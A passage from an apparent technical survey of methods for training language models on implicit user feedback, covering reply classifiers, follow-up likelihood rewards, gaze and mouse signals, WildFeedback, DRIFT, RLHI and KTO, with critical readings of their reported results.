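They then trained a classifier, based on the 355-million-parameter language model RoBERTa-large, to predict the label from the conversation and the bot's message. Because the classifier doesn't use the user's reply, it can score new candidates. For each turn, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate responses, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. BlenderBot's weights stayed the same.

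Five crowdworkers voted on each comparison between a pick and BlenderBot's ordinary response. The net win rate below is the percentage of comparisons the pick won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labeled which responses were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Test of the user's reply | Classifier accuracy | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly |
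|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Replied | 67.8% | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| 20 words or more | 76.1% | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 words or more | 62.4% | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | 60.3% | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, 5 words or more | 67.0% | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | 67.5% | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

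The accuracies come from balanced data, where guessing would score 50%, so even the best classifier was often wrong. Still, the 20-word proxy won 43% of its comparisons and lost 31%, and the joy proxy won 36.5% and lost 27%. Only these two results were significant at the 5% level. Choosing the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a net win rate of only +3, so the gains probably didn't come just from having 20 candidates.

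The "replied" proxy did worst. Its picks were no better liked than ordinary responses and were controversial more often, perhaps because provocative responses tend to get replies. The researchers suggest the same explanation for the increase in unfriendly responses under the 20-word test, since a long reply can be an angry rant. But that increase may be chance, because if each rate is based on 200 responses, the difference is 25 unfriendly responses against 18. The fall in controversial responses under the joy proxy, from 34 to 17, is less likely to be chance. The researchers point out that this fall could also have a downside if the chatbot avoids serious subjects too.

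All of the proxies increased the share of responses that ask for information, from 32.5% at baseline to between 41% and 60%. That might suit small talk, but a user who gets a good summary of a report may have no reason to write again, so the "replied" proxy would penalize responses that finished the job.

### How likely is a complaint?

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, scored responses without the logs or the classifier. They wrote a fixed list of follow-up messages and measured the probability a language model assigned to each one after a given response. They reasoned that a model trained on conversations would assign a higher probability to thanks after good answers and to complaints after bad ones.

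The list covers three aspects of helpfulness (understanding, engagingness and instruction-following), with ten positive and ten negative messages for each. For instruction-following, one positive message is "You did a fantastic job following my instructions" and one negative message is "You didn't adhere to my instructions." If F⁺ and F⁻ are the positive and negative messages for one aspect, and p is the model's probability, the score for that aspect is

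$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x,y)$$

The final score is the average over the three aspects.

Suppose the list contains only one message of praise and one complaint. After the paragraph in the running example, the model gives the praise a log-probability of −22 and the complaint −18, so the paragraph scores −4. After a bulleted summary, the values are −19 and −21, so the summary scores +2. Longer messages have lower log-probabilities because every token lowers the total, but this doesn't favor any candidate because all candidates are scored with the same list.

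Both halves of the formula improve accuracy. On eight sets of human or model preferences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored the preferred response higher 66.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without the positive messages and to 54.7% without the negative ones. Scoring a response by its own probability, with no follow-up messages, was 56.3% accurate. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs, reached 76.3%.

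Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by having it write several responses to each of 100,000 prompts and scoring them all. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen response in a DPO pair and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response. They dropped prompts where the two scores were equal. When Llama scored its own responses this way, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. With the same procedure, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 29.7% to 28.8%.

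Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the scoring model to write feedback. They trained it on 100,000 critiques of responses from an existing dataset, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the first person as if the user were speaking. The model's accuracy on the preference sets rose to 71.0%. With the new scores, the win rate after DPO was 34.2% for Llama and 34.3% for Qwen. With ArmoRM's scores instead, Llama's win rate was 41.4%, so a developer who already has a strong reward model would have little reason to switch.

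This procedure uses no reactions from real users, and the messages on the list are generic. A model can infer from the prompt that "You didn't adhere to my instructions" is a likely reply to the paragraph, but nothing in the prompt indicates that this user would prefer a response without the methodology.

### Mouse, gaze and keywords

The study of mouse movement and gaze by Chang and colleagues is closer to Joachims's setting, because workers often saw two responses side by side. They chose Wikipedia topics they wanted to learn about and asked questions of models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dataset holds 1,336 multi-turn questions, 695 of them from side-by-side comparisons. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and, by webcam, which character the worker was looking at. After reading, the worker marked which response was better.

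Chang and colleagues turned these recordings into features such as the time spent on each response and how far down the worker read. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, then predicted the worker's choice. Workers tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read it to the end. Mouse data helped most with long responses, where workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, while gaze data was more useful for short ones.

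The reported rise in accuracy from 55% to 64% is probably somewhat too large. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using the full dataset, including the parts they later used for testing, which tends to inflate results. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. The text-only baseline is also low because the responses all came from capable models and the workers knew little about the topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly guessed the preferred response from the text 53% of the time.

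They also used the predictions to train eight small models with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1-mini rated the models' outputs from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone improved the average rating by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that also used the mouse improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it made the predictions slightly more accurate. Training on the workers' stated preferences improved the rating by only 0.11, but those runs used ordinary DPO, so this isn't a fair comparison of stated and implicit preferences.

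The main limitation is that this reward model needs a recording as input. It can compare two responses that somebody has read, but it can't choose among 20 unread candidates as the BlenderBot classifier does, and every new round of training would need new readers.

At the other extreme, *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on a list of words in the user's follow-up message. Terms such as "incorrect" or "redo" count −1, and terms such as "thanks" or "continue" count up to +1. The method shrinks the reward if the message is about something quite different from the previous one, since a change of subject is hard to interpret. The complaint in the running example contains none of these four terms, so a list like this could easily miss it.

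The reward updates a profile of the user, while the language model stays frozen. The system uses the profile to rank stored notes about that user's preferences, such as "show each step" when solving algebra, and adds the highest-ranked notes to the prompt. The profile is two lists of numbers, a long-term one that persists across sessions and a short-term one that resets each session. Both move toward the notes the system has just used if the reward is above the user's running average, and away from them if it is below.

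But a complaint may have nothing to do with the notes. If the user complains even though a relevant note was in the prompt, the model probably failed to follow it, so Hao and colleagues multiply the update by 0.2. If no relevant note was there, they attribute the complaint to the selection of notes and multiply by 0.9. Without this correction, the profiles grew disproportionately large and drifted in the wrong direction.

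The system was tested on math and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each over 60 sessions. It completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for a system that writes itself a summary after each session, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer sessions ran out of turns (26.4% against 28.8%), and users had to write about 7% less. The same system without the profile completed 52.0% of tasks and ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions. A system with no memory completed 54.3%, so most of the profile's gain in completed tasks came from offsetting the harm done by badly chosen notes. Simulated users may complain in more predictable words than real people do, which would make a keyword list seem to work better than it would with real people.

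### From scores to rankings

Sorting several responses to one prompt by their scores gives a ranking. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings of any length. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

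With two responses, this reduces to Bradley-Terry. A developer can also train a policy on whole rankings by replacing each reward r with its DPO expression. The uncomputable Z(x) cancels again because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by the same factor.

Suppose a scorer rates four candidates for the running example:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A: three clear bullets | 2.0 |
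| B: three bullets, one of them vague | 1.8 |
| C: five bullets | 0.5 |
| D: the original paragraph | −1.0 |

The probability that A comes first is e^2.0 divided by the sum of all four exponentials, or 7.39 / 15.46, which is about 0.48. Once A is removed, B ranks first among the remaining three with probability 0.75, and C then ranks above D with probability 0.82. The product of these probabilities, about 0.29, is the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D. Swapping A and B gives a ranking with probability of about 0.25, so the scorer hardly distinguishes between the two rankings.

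The developer can instead break the ranking into pairs. Four responses make six pairs, and K responses make K(K − 1)/2:

| Pair | Score gap | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 55% |
| A over C | 1.5 | 82% |
| A over D | 3.0 | 95% |
| B over C | 1.3 | 79% |
| B over D | 2.8 | 94% |
| C over D | 1.5 | 82% |

Pairs work with ordinary DPO and don't require a complete ranking. Joachims's searcher, for instance, supplied only 5 of the 45 possible pairs among ten results. But the six pairs above aren't independent evidence, because if the scorer is badly wrong about A, three of them are wrong.

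Zhang and colleagues would keep only the pair A over D, because pairs with nearly equal scores may confuse the policy, and A is indeed barely more likely than B to be the better response. But this discards B and C. The policy can learn from A and D that bullets are better than a paragraph, but the evidence that three bullets are better than five was in the pairs that include C. DPO also ignores the size of the score gap, so A over D would count the same if the scores were 0.1 apart.

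Keeping only the extremes also makes the scorer's errors matter more, because responses it overrates are likely to end up at the top. In the BlenderBot experiment, responses selected using the "replied" classifier had an average classifier score of 0.999, compared with 0.957 for ordinary responses, but crowdworkers liked the selected responses no better.

A compromise is to drop only pairs with close scores. With a minimum gap of 1, five of the six pairs above remain, including both that compare three bullets with five. The right minimum depends on the scorer's scale. The BlenderBot classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a minimum gap of 1 would discard practically every pair. Using those scores directly in the Bradley-Terry formula could never give one response more than a 73% chance of beating another. The order of the candidates is still usable, but a developer who wants probabilities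 has to rescale the scores first, ideally against human comparisons.

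## Building preference pairs from dissatisfied replies

When a user complains about a response, a developer can use that response (the paragraph, in the running example) as the rejected half of a preference pair. A stronger model, the model being trained, or the user must then write the chosen response.

A writer who sees only the original prompt makes another attempt at the task, but one who also sees the user's complaint can correct exactly what the user disliked, including things the prompt never mentioned.

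### A stronger model writes the better answer

Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback from the WildChat conversations in which GPT-4o had found dissatisfaction. Applied to the running example, their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the conversation and lists the user's preferences in complete sentences, using only the user's feedback. The list might be "The user prefers bullet points" and "The user does not want the methodology included."
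2. The conversation up to the paragraph becomes the prompt. It stops before the complaint.
3. The paragraph becomes the rejected response.
4. GPT-4o answers the same prompt again, with the list of preferences as its system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Its three bullets become the chosen response.

Some users want harmful content, so the instructions in the last step also include the sentence "The response should be safe." The procedure yielded 20,281 pairs.

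Shi and colleagues also made an on-policy version, in which the model being trained writes both responses. It writes the rejected response from the prompt alone and the chosen one from the prompt and the list of preferences. The paragraph that annoyed the user is no longer in the data. If the model writes three bullets on its first attempt, the rejected response already does what the prompt asked, and the two responses differ mainly in the methodology.

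Small models often failed to follow the list. GPT-4o judged the responses in a sample of 500 pairs, using the list as a checklist. It preferred the intended response more than 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. Shi and colleagues therefore discarded the on-policy pairs that failed this check, which left 11,509 for Qwen 2, 9,194 for Phi 3 and 10,659 for Llama 3. They kept all the GPT-4o pairs, so the judge might not have preferred the chosen response in up to 30% of those, or about 6,000.

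This filter can't catch a preference that the prompt doesn't support, because the checklist contains the same preference. For example, a summary passes the check partly because it omits the methodology. When GPT-4o judged without the checklist, it often favored the response written without the preferences. The policy doesn't see the preferences during training either.

Shi and colleagues then trained each model with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and one pass of DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on data built from UltraFeedback prompts, which involves no users. In the GPT-4o version of that data, GPT-4o wrote two responses to each of 20,000 prompts and picked the better one. In the on-policy version, each model wrote five responses, GPT-4o chose the best, and one of the other four was used as the rejected response.

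The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts.

| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 / 15.4 | 22.9 / 20.6 | 28.7 / 24.9 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o | 34.9 / 32.4 | 34.2 / 32.9 | 39.4 / 27.9 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o | 32.5 / 30.5 | 32.2 / 32.6 | 40.6 / 27.6 |
| WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0 / 30.1 | 30.1 / 22.1 | 42.6 / 36.1 |
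| UltraFeedback, on-policy | 27.2 / 28.7 | 28.8 / 20.2 | 38.3 / 29.2 |

Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently beats UltraFeedback. Across all their measures, it is ahead in 19 of 24 comparisons, but the margins are small compared with the gains over the untrained models. Phi 3 gained 10.6 points on AlpacaEval from GPT-4o's WildFeedback pairs and 8.2 points from the UltraFeedback pairs, which weren't based on user complaints. So most of the improvement doesn't depend on user feedback. Even the remaining 2.4 points might come from the prompts, which in WildFeedback are real conversations averaging 929 tokens, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback.

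On held-out WildChat conversations, GPT-4o preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time. The WildFeedback model's win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4o was given the users' preferences.

### The current policy writes the better answer

GPT-4o's chosen responses need a stronger model, and they stay the same while the policy improves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, keep the real complaint as the source of the rejected response but have the policy write new chosen responses in every round:

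1. Collect each prompt x together with the response y⁻ that the user complained about. WildFeedback supplied about 11,000 of these.
2. As a warm start, run DPO on 491 pairs that the logs already contain, in which a user complained about one response and was satisfied with the revised one.
3. Have the current policy write a new response y⁺ to each x.
4. Run one pass of DPO with y⁺ as the chosen response and y⁻ as the rejected one.
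5. Return to step 3 with the updated policy.

With user data, no judge checks that y⁺ is better than y⁻. In the running example, the policy writes another summary, and the method assumes the new summary is better than the paragraph. This assumption is reasonable for this data because the policy is newer than the models in the logs. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from WildChat, Qwen2.5-7B scores 48.7 before this training, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0. If a developer used recent logs from the policy itself, the new response could easily repeat the old mistake.

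#### The argument about vanishing gradients

Wang and colleagues contrast DRIFT with SPIN, an earlier method. On user data, SPIN takes responses that satisfied users as chosen and the policy's own responses as rejected. To see why this might stall, write s for the DPO margin, so that the loss is −log σ(s). The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-s)\,d, \qquad d = \nabla\log\pi(y^+|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-|x)$$

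Suppose the policy has learned to imitate the satisfying responses perfectly. Then y⁺ and y⁻ come from the same distribution. Any given response is as likely to appear on one side as on the other, so the average of d is zero and the updates cancel. Only variation in the weight σ(−s) can leave something over, and Wang and colleagues show that the average update is no longer than

$$\frac{\beta}{4}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

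If the margins hardly differ between pairs, this is close to zero. In DRIFT, another model wrote y⁻, so the two replies in a pair don't become alike in this way.

The paper also proves a lower bound for DRIFT. Suppose that a share p of the pairs have a weight of at least τ, and that d has an average length of at least Δ in those pairs. Then the average length of the individual gradients is at least βτpΔ. This is correct, but it doesn't separate the two methods, because SPIN's pairs could satisfy the lower bound too. The upper bound for SPIN concerns the length of the average gradient, which can be small even when the individual gradients are large, since gradients in opposite directions cancel.

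According to a further theorem, a small step along the DPO gradient raises the true quality of responses. The theorem assumes that when the chosen response is clearly better, the update points toward higher quality on average. The proof leaves out pairs in which the chosen response is worse, which could move the policy toward lower quality. The theory therefore gives a good reason why SPIN can stall, but the evidence that DRIFT improves a model comes from the experiments.

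#### Results

The table shows the original models, the models after the warm start, and each method after two rounds. SPIN had only about 4,000 examples because satisfied users are less common. IterDPO is a baseline in which the policy generates both responses and is given the complaint only when generating the chosen one. It closely resembles the on-policy version of WildFeedback, without the checklist filter.

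| Model and training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| Warm start only | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 20.6 | 29.0 |
| IterDPO | 46.2 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| Warm start only | 54.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| SPIN | 44.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |
| IterDPO | 51.4 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
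| DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

DRIFT clearly beats SPIN and IterDPO, and its 14B model exceeds GPT-4o-mini's WildBench score of 57.1. When Wang and colleagues extended the 7B model's training to five rounds, its score peaked at 52.5 in round four and fell to 51.2 in round five.

The AlpacaEval gains are weaker than they look. More than half of the 7B model's nine-point rise came from the 491 warm-start pairs. With the length adjustment, its total rise shrinks to three points, and the 14B model ends slightly below its warm-start score. The 14B model's WildBench answers had become 22% longer, and longer answers tend to score higher when the judge doesn't adjust for length. The WildBench gains of about three points are more convincing, although WildBench draws on the same collection of conversations as the training data. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, gained one point after the first round and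 almost nothing after the second.

It is also unclear how much the complaints contribute. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determined the rejected responses. After two rounds, the 14B model scored 59.3 on WildBench with UltraFeedback and 58.3 with real complaints, while the 7B model scored 50.3 with UltraFeedback and 51.7 with real complaints. Real complaints are therefore a usable source of rejected responses, but not clearly a better one than GPT-4's scores. The baselines lack a useful control, which would pair the policy's new responses with logged responses that drew no complaint.

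In these runs, the policy's input for writing y⁺ included the complaint and an instruction to improve. Wang and colleagues also tested a version with only the original prompt as input. After two rounds, the 7B model trained this way scored 51.0 on WildBench instead of 51.7, and 45.5 on AlpacaEval instead of 46.6. DRIFT evidently makes little use of what the user said beyond the fact that they disliked the response.

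### The policy rewrites its answer for a particular user

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method that depends more on the content of the reply and has two variants.

In the variant with user-guided rewrites, GPT-4o first finds follow-up messages that retry the same task and add feedback. These make up 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat. The policy then revises its own response using the follow-up message, with instructions not to mention the feedback and not to make the response much longer unless the user wants that. In the running example, the paragraph is the rejected response and the policy's three-bullet revision is the chosen one.

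The prompt in each pair also includes a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered. A language model infers the persona from the user's messages across many conversations. The loss is standard DPO, with the persona included in the input to both the policy and the reference model. If the persona includes "prefers short summaries without technical background", the policy can associate the missing methodology with that preference instead of learning to omit methodology for everyone.

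The variant with user-based rewards handles requests that had no follow-up message. The policy generates 64 responses to each request, and a reward model scores them with the persona as an additional input. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The policy generates new candidates as training proceeds.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the last five conversations of each of 100 held-out users. OpenAI's o3 played the user and compared each response with ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the share of comparisons the model won, with and without a persona in its prompt.

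| Training | Without persona | With persona | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites from scratch, without the feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.2 |
| Rewards without a persona | 47.9 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| User-based rewards | 51.3 | 52.5 | 77.9 |

The rewrites from scratch serve as a control because they use the same pipeline without giving the policy the old response or the follow-up message. They account for about 14 of the 19.5 points that user-guided rewrites gained without a persona. The feedback therefore contributed about six points on the users' own conversations and only half a point on AlpacaEval. The persona also makes little difference on AlpacaEval, which has no particular user, but it helps when the judge scores how well a response suits the person. On that measure, user-based rewards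 reached 61.0%, compared with 52.7% for rewards without a persona.

Ten human raters each judged 50 turns and preferred the two trained variants to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

The researchers used a reward model to discard any rewrite that scored below the original response. They also dropped pairs whose rejected response was short or very poor, and pairs whose scores were more than 1 apart. The last rule is the opposite of discarding close pairs in a ranking. They chose it because they reasoned that a large gap often arises when responses reflect different interpretations of an ambiguous prompt. With these filters, the gain on users' conversations was more than 20 points, compared with only 2.5 without them. So a good part of the supervision that seems to come from users comes from the reward model.

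To avoid training Llama on text from OpenAI's models, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama rewrite all the assistant's responses. This further weakens the link to real feedback. In the running example, Llama might produce three good bullets, and the next message in the data would still be "I asked for bullets." The policy would then revise a response that didn't have the fault. The reward filter should remove some of these cases, but a harmless rewrite of a good response can pass.

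The researchers also applied the rewrites to 10,000 flawed math solutions, where simulated users said which step looked wrong but not how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users had human annotations of each step, so their feedback was more reliable than an ordinary complaint.

### The user writes the better answer

Users of a writing assistant may fix the text themselves. Suppose the user in the running example pastes the paragraph into a document, breaks it into three bullets and deletes the methodology. The draft can then serve as the rejected response and the edited text as the chosen one, without a detector to interpret a complaint or a model to infer what the user meant.

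Edits can also produce precise pairs. If a user changes only the last sentence of a draft, the policy assigns everything before it the same probability in both versions. That shared text cancels in the DPO loss, so the training signal comes only from the changed ending. The bulleted version differs from the paragraph almost from the first token, so less cancels in that pair.

The best-known early work on edits from language model users is by Gao and others (2024). As Wang and colleagues summarize it, Gao's team inferred a writer's hidden preferences from edits and used a separate module to apply them to later drafts, leaving the language model unchanged instead of training it on such pairs. Two later methods, by Shaikh and others (2025) and Tucker and others (2024), come closer to using pairs. Both start from a handful of texts the user has supplied and treat them as better than the model's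 own attempts and its intermediate revisions.

An edit comes without an explanation. The user may have deleted the methodology because it was wrong, because the readers already know it, or because the text had to fit on a slide. Users also add things that the model had no way to know, such as a colleague's name or last week's sales figure. If the edited text becomes the chosen response to the original prompt, training on it encourages the policy to make up such details. Developers would do well to discard edits that introduce facts the prompt doesn't contain.

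### Training on labels alone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied KTO, which needs no chosen response, to the feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They noted that one of their five feedback classes, in which the user rephrases a request, would also suit DPO. The answer to the old wording could be the rejected response and the answer to the new wording the chosen one, assuming that the later answer is better. They chose KTO because such pairs could be built from only that class.

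They started with Mistral-7B, a pretrained model without chat training, and fine-tuned it on 8,448 responses that users had praised. Then they ran KTO with praised responses as positive examples and criticized ones as negative. They had about 15 times as many negative examples as positive ones, so they sampled negatives only from the two classes in which the user says the response is wrong. The paragraph in the running example would qualify because the reply corrects it.

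The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred each trained model to the original Mistral-7B. Eurus and FsfairX are open reward models.

| Training | Eurus | FsfairX | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chat responses | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised responses | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised responses, then KTO | 74% | 75% | 79% |

The top row is the baseline. A model that has never learned to chat improves a great deal from any decent conversations, so a 79% win rate means little by itself. Selecting praised responses instead of random ones added three to six points, and KTO added another one to four, though some of that gain could come from the KTO model's extra training. The negative labels seem to help a little, despite the detector's low precision.

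### When one user's wish becomes a general habit

Most of these constructions produce the same pair for the running example. The chosen response has three bullets and no methodology, and the rejected response is the original paragraph. DPO compares only the total probabilities of the two responses, so the policy can reduce the loss by writing bullets or by leaving out the methodology. The prompt justifies only the bullets, but the policy can learn to omit methodology from all summaries.

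Real logs contain the same mixture. In one WildChat conversation that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reproduces, a user asks for 20 summer camp themes and then writes "give me 20 more make them creative". The original request didn't mention creativity. In another, a user complains that the answer is too short, and the original prompt had asked for a 2,000-word essay. Both messages are labeled "re-attempt with feedback" and lead to a rewrite.

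One such pair would hardly change a model, but many pairs can bias it because only complaints produce them. Unrelated wishes might otherwise roughly cancel out. Suppose 100 people ask for summaries and every response includes the methodology. Ten people object, and the other 90 are content and say nothing. The training data then has ten pairs in favor of omitting the methodology and none in favor of keeping it. Complaints about a missing methodology would appear only after a retrained model began omitting it for people who wanted it, so a single training run on old logs would not include them.

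How much harm this does depends on how many users share the wish. The personas of 5,000 WildChat users in the same paper give some idea. About 85% preferred a serious, professional tone and 5% a casual one, so a policy that learned formality from complaints would suit most people. But 36% preferred concise responses and 50% expansive ones, so a policy that learned brevity from complaints would make responses worse for the larger group.

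The constructions carry this risk to different degrees:

| Construction | Likely chosen response | Risk that omission becomes a habit |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o | Bullets without methodology | High, because the training prompt doesn't contain the wish |
| WildFeedback, on-policy | Bullets without methodology | High, and the omission may be the main difference |
| DRIFT, complaint shown | Bullets without methodology | High |
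| DRIFT, original prompt only | Bullets, probably with methodology | Low |
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites | Bullets without methodology | Lower if the persona mentions the wish |
| RLHI, user-based rewards | The response that best fits the persona | Lower, because the persona is in the prompt |
| User edits | The user's bullets without methodology | High |
| KTO on extracted labels | None | Low, but the whole paragraph counts as bad |

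The simplest protection is to hide the complaint from the writer, as the restricted version of DRIFT and rewriting from scratch both do. The response then can't be shaped by a wish that appears only in the complaint. This also discards the user's explanation, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can be small on general benchmarks. For IterDPO, hiding the complaint even raised the 7B model's WildBench score from 46.2 to 49.7. One possible explanation is that the model had been learning habits from the chosen responses that nothing in the prompts called for.

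KTO only partly solves this problem. If the user had received three good bullets and objected only to the methodology, the reply would still be labeled "bad", and training would make the policy less likely to write a summary that did everything the prompt asked.

A persona connects a user's preference to a reason only if the user has expressed that preference often enough for the persona to include it. If someone wants the methodology removed from a single report, their persona won't include that request. The rewrite would then teach the model to omit the methodology without any explanation, as in WildFeedback.

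Another option is to remove unsupported wishes before anyone writes the chosen response. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) checked whether feedback should apply to every user with the same question, and the same check could be used here. In WildFeedback, it would come after the list of preferences and before GPT-4o's new answer, and would delete the line about the methodology. Shi and colleagues used a related step only for their test set. They grouped prompts and preferences into 70 clusters and kept the ten most typical examples from each, which left 540 after cleaning. Applying that step to the training data would remove rare wishes but keep common ones such as brevity, even for prompts that give no reason to be brief.

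Deleting the wish also discards a legitimate instruction. A developer could instead build two pairs from the reply. The pair for "I asked for bullets" would keep the original prompt, with three bullets including the methodology as the chosen response and the paragraph as the rejected one. The pair for "leave out the methodology" would add the paragraph and the user's reply to the prompt. Its chosen response would be three bullets without the methodology, and its rejected response would be three bullets with it. The policy could then learn to omit the methodology when asked, because the request is part of the prompt.

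## Turning replies into textual critiques and revised answers

A preference pair that ranks three bullets above a paragraph doesn't record whether the user preferred the format, the shorter length or the omission of methodology. The policy has to learn the reason from many such pairs. A critique, meaning text describing what is wrong with a response or how to change it, can include the reason. It also needs only one response, which is all a chat log has. But the DPO and KTO losses don't take critiques as input, so developers usually have a model use the critique to revise the answer, then train on the revision.

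### What critiques contain

A user who dislikes the paragraph in the running example could give the model more or less to work with:

- "Wrong": "That's not what I wanted." This is worth no more than a thumbs down.
- "Wrong because": "I asked for bullets." The user names the fault, and the model has to find the repair.
- "Change it to": "Leave out the methodology." The user specifies the change, or even writes out the three bullets.

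We can compare these using Weston's simulated teacher, which responded to the same questions with different amounts of detail. The table shows the accuracy of forward prediction (learning to predict the teacher's reply) when only 10% of the logged answers were right.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Short stories | Films |
|---|---|---|
| "No, that's incorrect" | 54% | 34% |
| A hint, such as "No, they are downstairs" | 99% | 58% |
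| A fact that supports the right answer | 99% | 44% |
| The right answer | 96% | 57% |

Any detail in the feedback helped a great deal. When only 1% of the logged answers were right, accuracy with hints dropped to 66% on the stories and 42% on the films, while accuracy with full answers stayed at 99% and 58%.

Users give different feedback when they are asked for it. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot ask dissatisfied users what it should have said. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were lines the bot could have used word for word, and another 24.5% contained such a line ("you could say hey, i'm 30"). The rest were instructions (14.5%) or lists of options (8%). All of these are "change it to" critiques. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues labeled by hand, where nobody had asked for feedback, bare statements that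 something was wrong were almost as common as corrections.

A bare complaint is good evidence that a response failed. But *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a complaint like "You are talking nonsense!" is little help in revising the response.

### Rewriting the reply as a critique

"I asked for bullets. And leave out the methodology" makes sense only beside the rest of the conversation. A self-contained critique might read:

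> The response should be three bullet points, as the user asked, instead of a paragraph. The user also wants the methodology left out, which the original request did not mention.

The number three comes from the prompt, and the word "paragraph" comes from the response. A model that rewrote the user's reply without seeing the prompt and response would leave out both details, and the revised answer might have six bullets.

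The final clause is the easiest part to lose. Without it, the critique might become "The response ignores the instructions to use bullets and omit the methodology." That is false because the user gave the second instruction only after reading the paragraph, and a developer who later reads the critique cannot tell which instruction the model ignored and which came later. The rewriting model can also invent a reason, such as that the methodology was too technical. The revision might then simplify the findings too, although the user never complained about them. A critique such as "The user prefers bullet points", the form used in WildFeedback, also goes beyond the reply because it turns a request about one report into a general preference.

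A developer can avoid these errors by giving the revising model the whole conversation, including the user's unedited reply. Rewriting the reply as a critique is more useful when a person or a filter has to read the critique alone, or when the reply contains several complaints. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* that their model repaired programs less often when the critique covered more bugs. If the reply in the running example were split into two critiques, the developer could apply the one about bullets and hold back the one about the methodology.

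### From critique to training example

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call their procedure imitation learning from language feedback. Applied to the running example, it would go like this:

1. Extract the critique c from the user's reply. (Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to write theirs.)
2. Show a model the prompt x, the paragraph y and the critique c, and have it write several revisions. Scheurer and colleagues generated five.
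3. Select one revision. They asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback and took the one with the highest probability of "Yes", averaged over five wordings of the question.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the selected revision y′, with only x as its input. The loss is −log π(y′|x).

Step 4 has to remove the critique from the prompt because the next person who asks for three bullets won't have complained yet. If the critique stayed, the policy would learn to repair a paragraph after a complaint but could still write a paragraph first. Removing it also removes the explanation for any change that the original prompt doesn't justify, such as adding the missing methodology.

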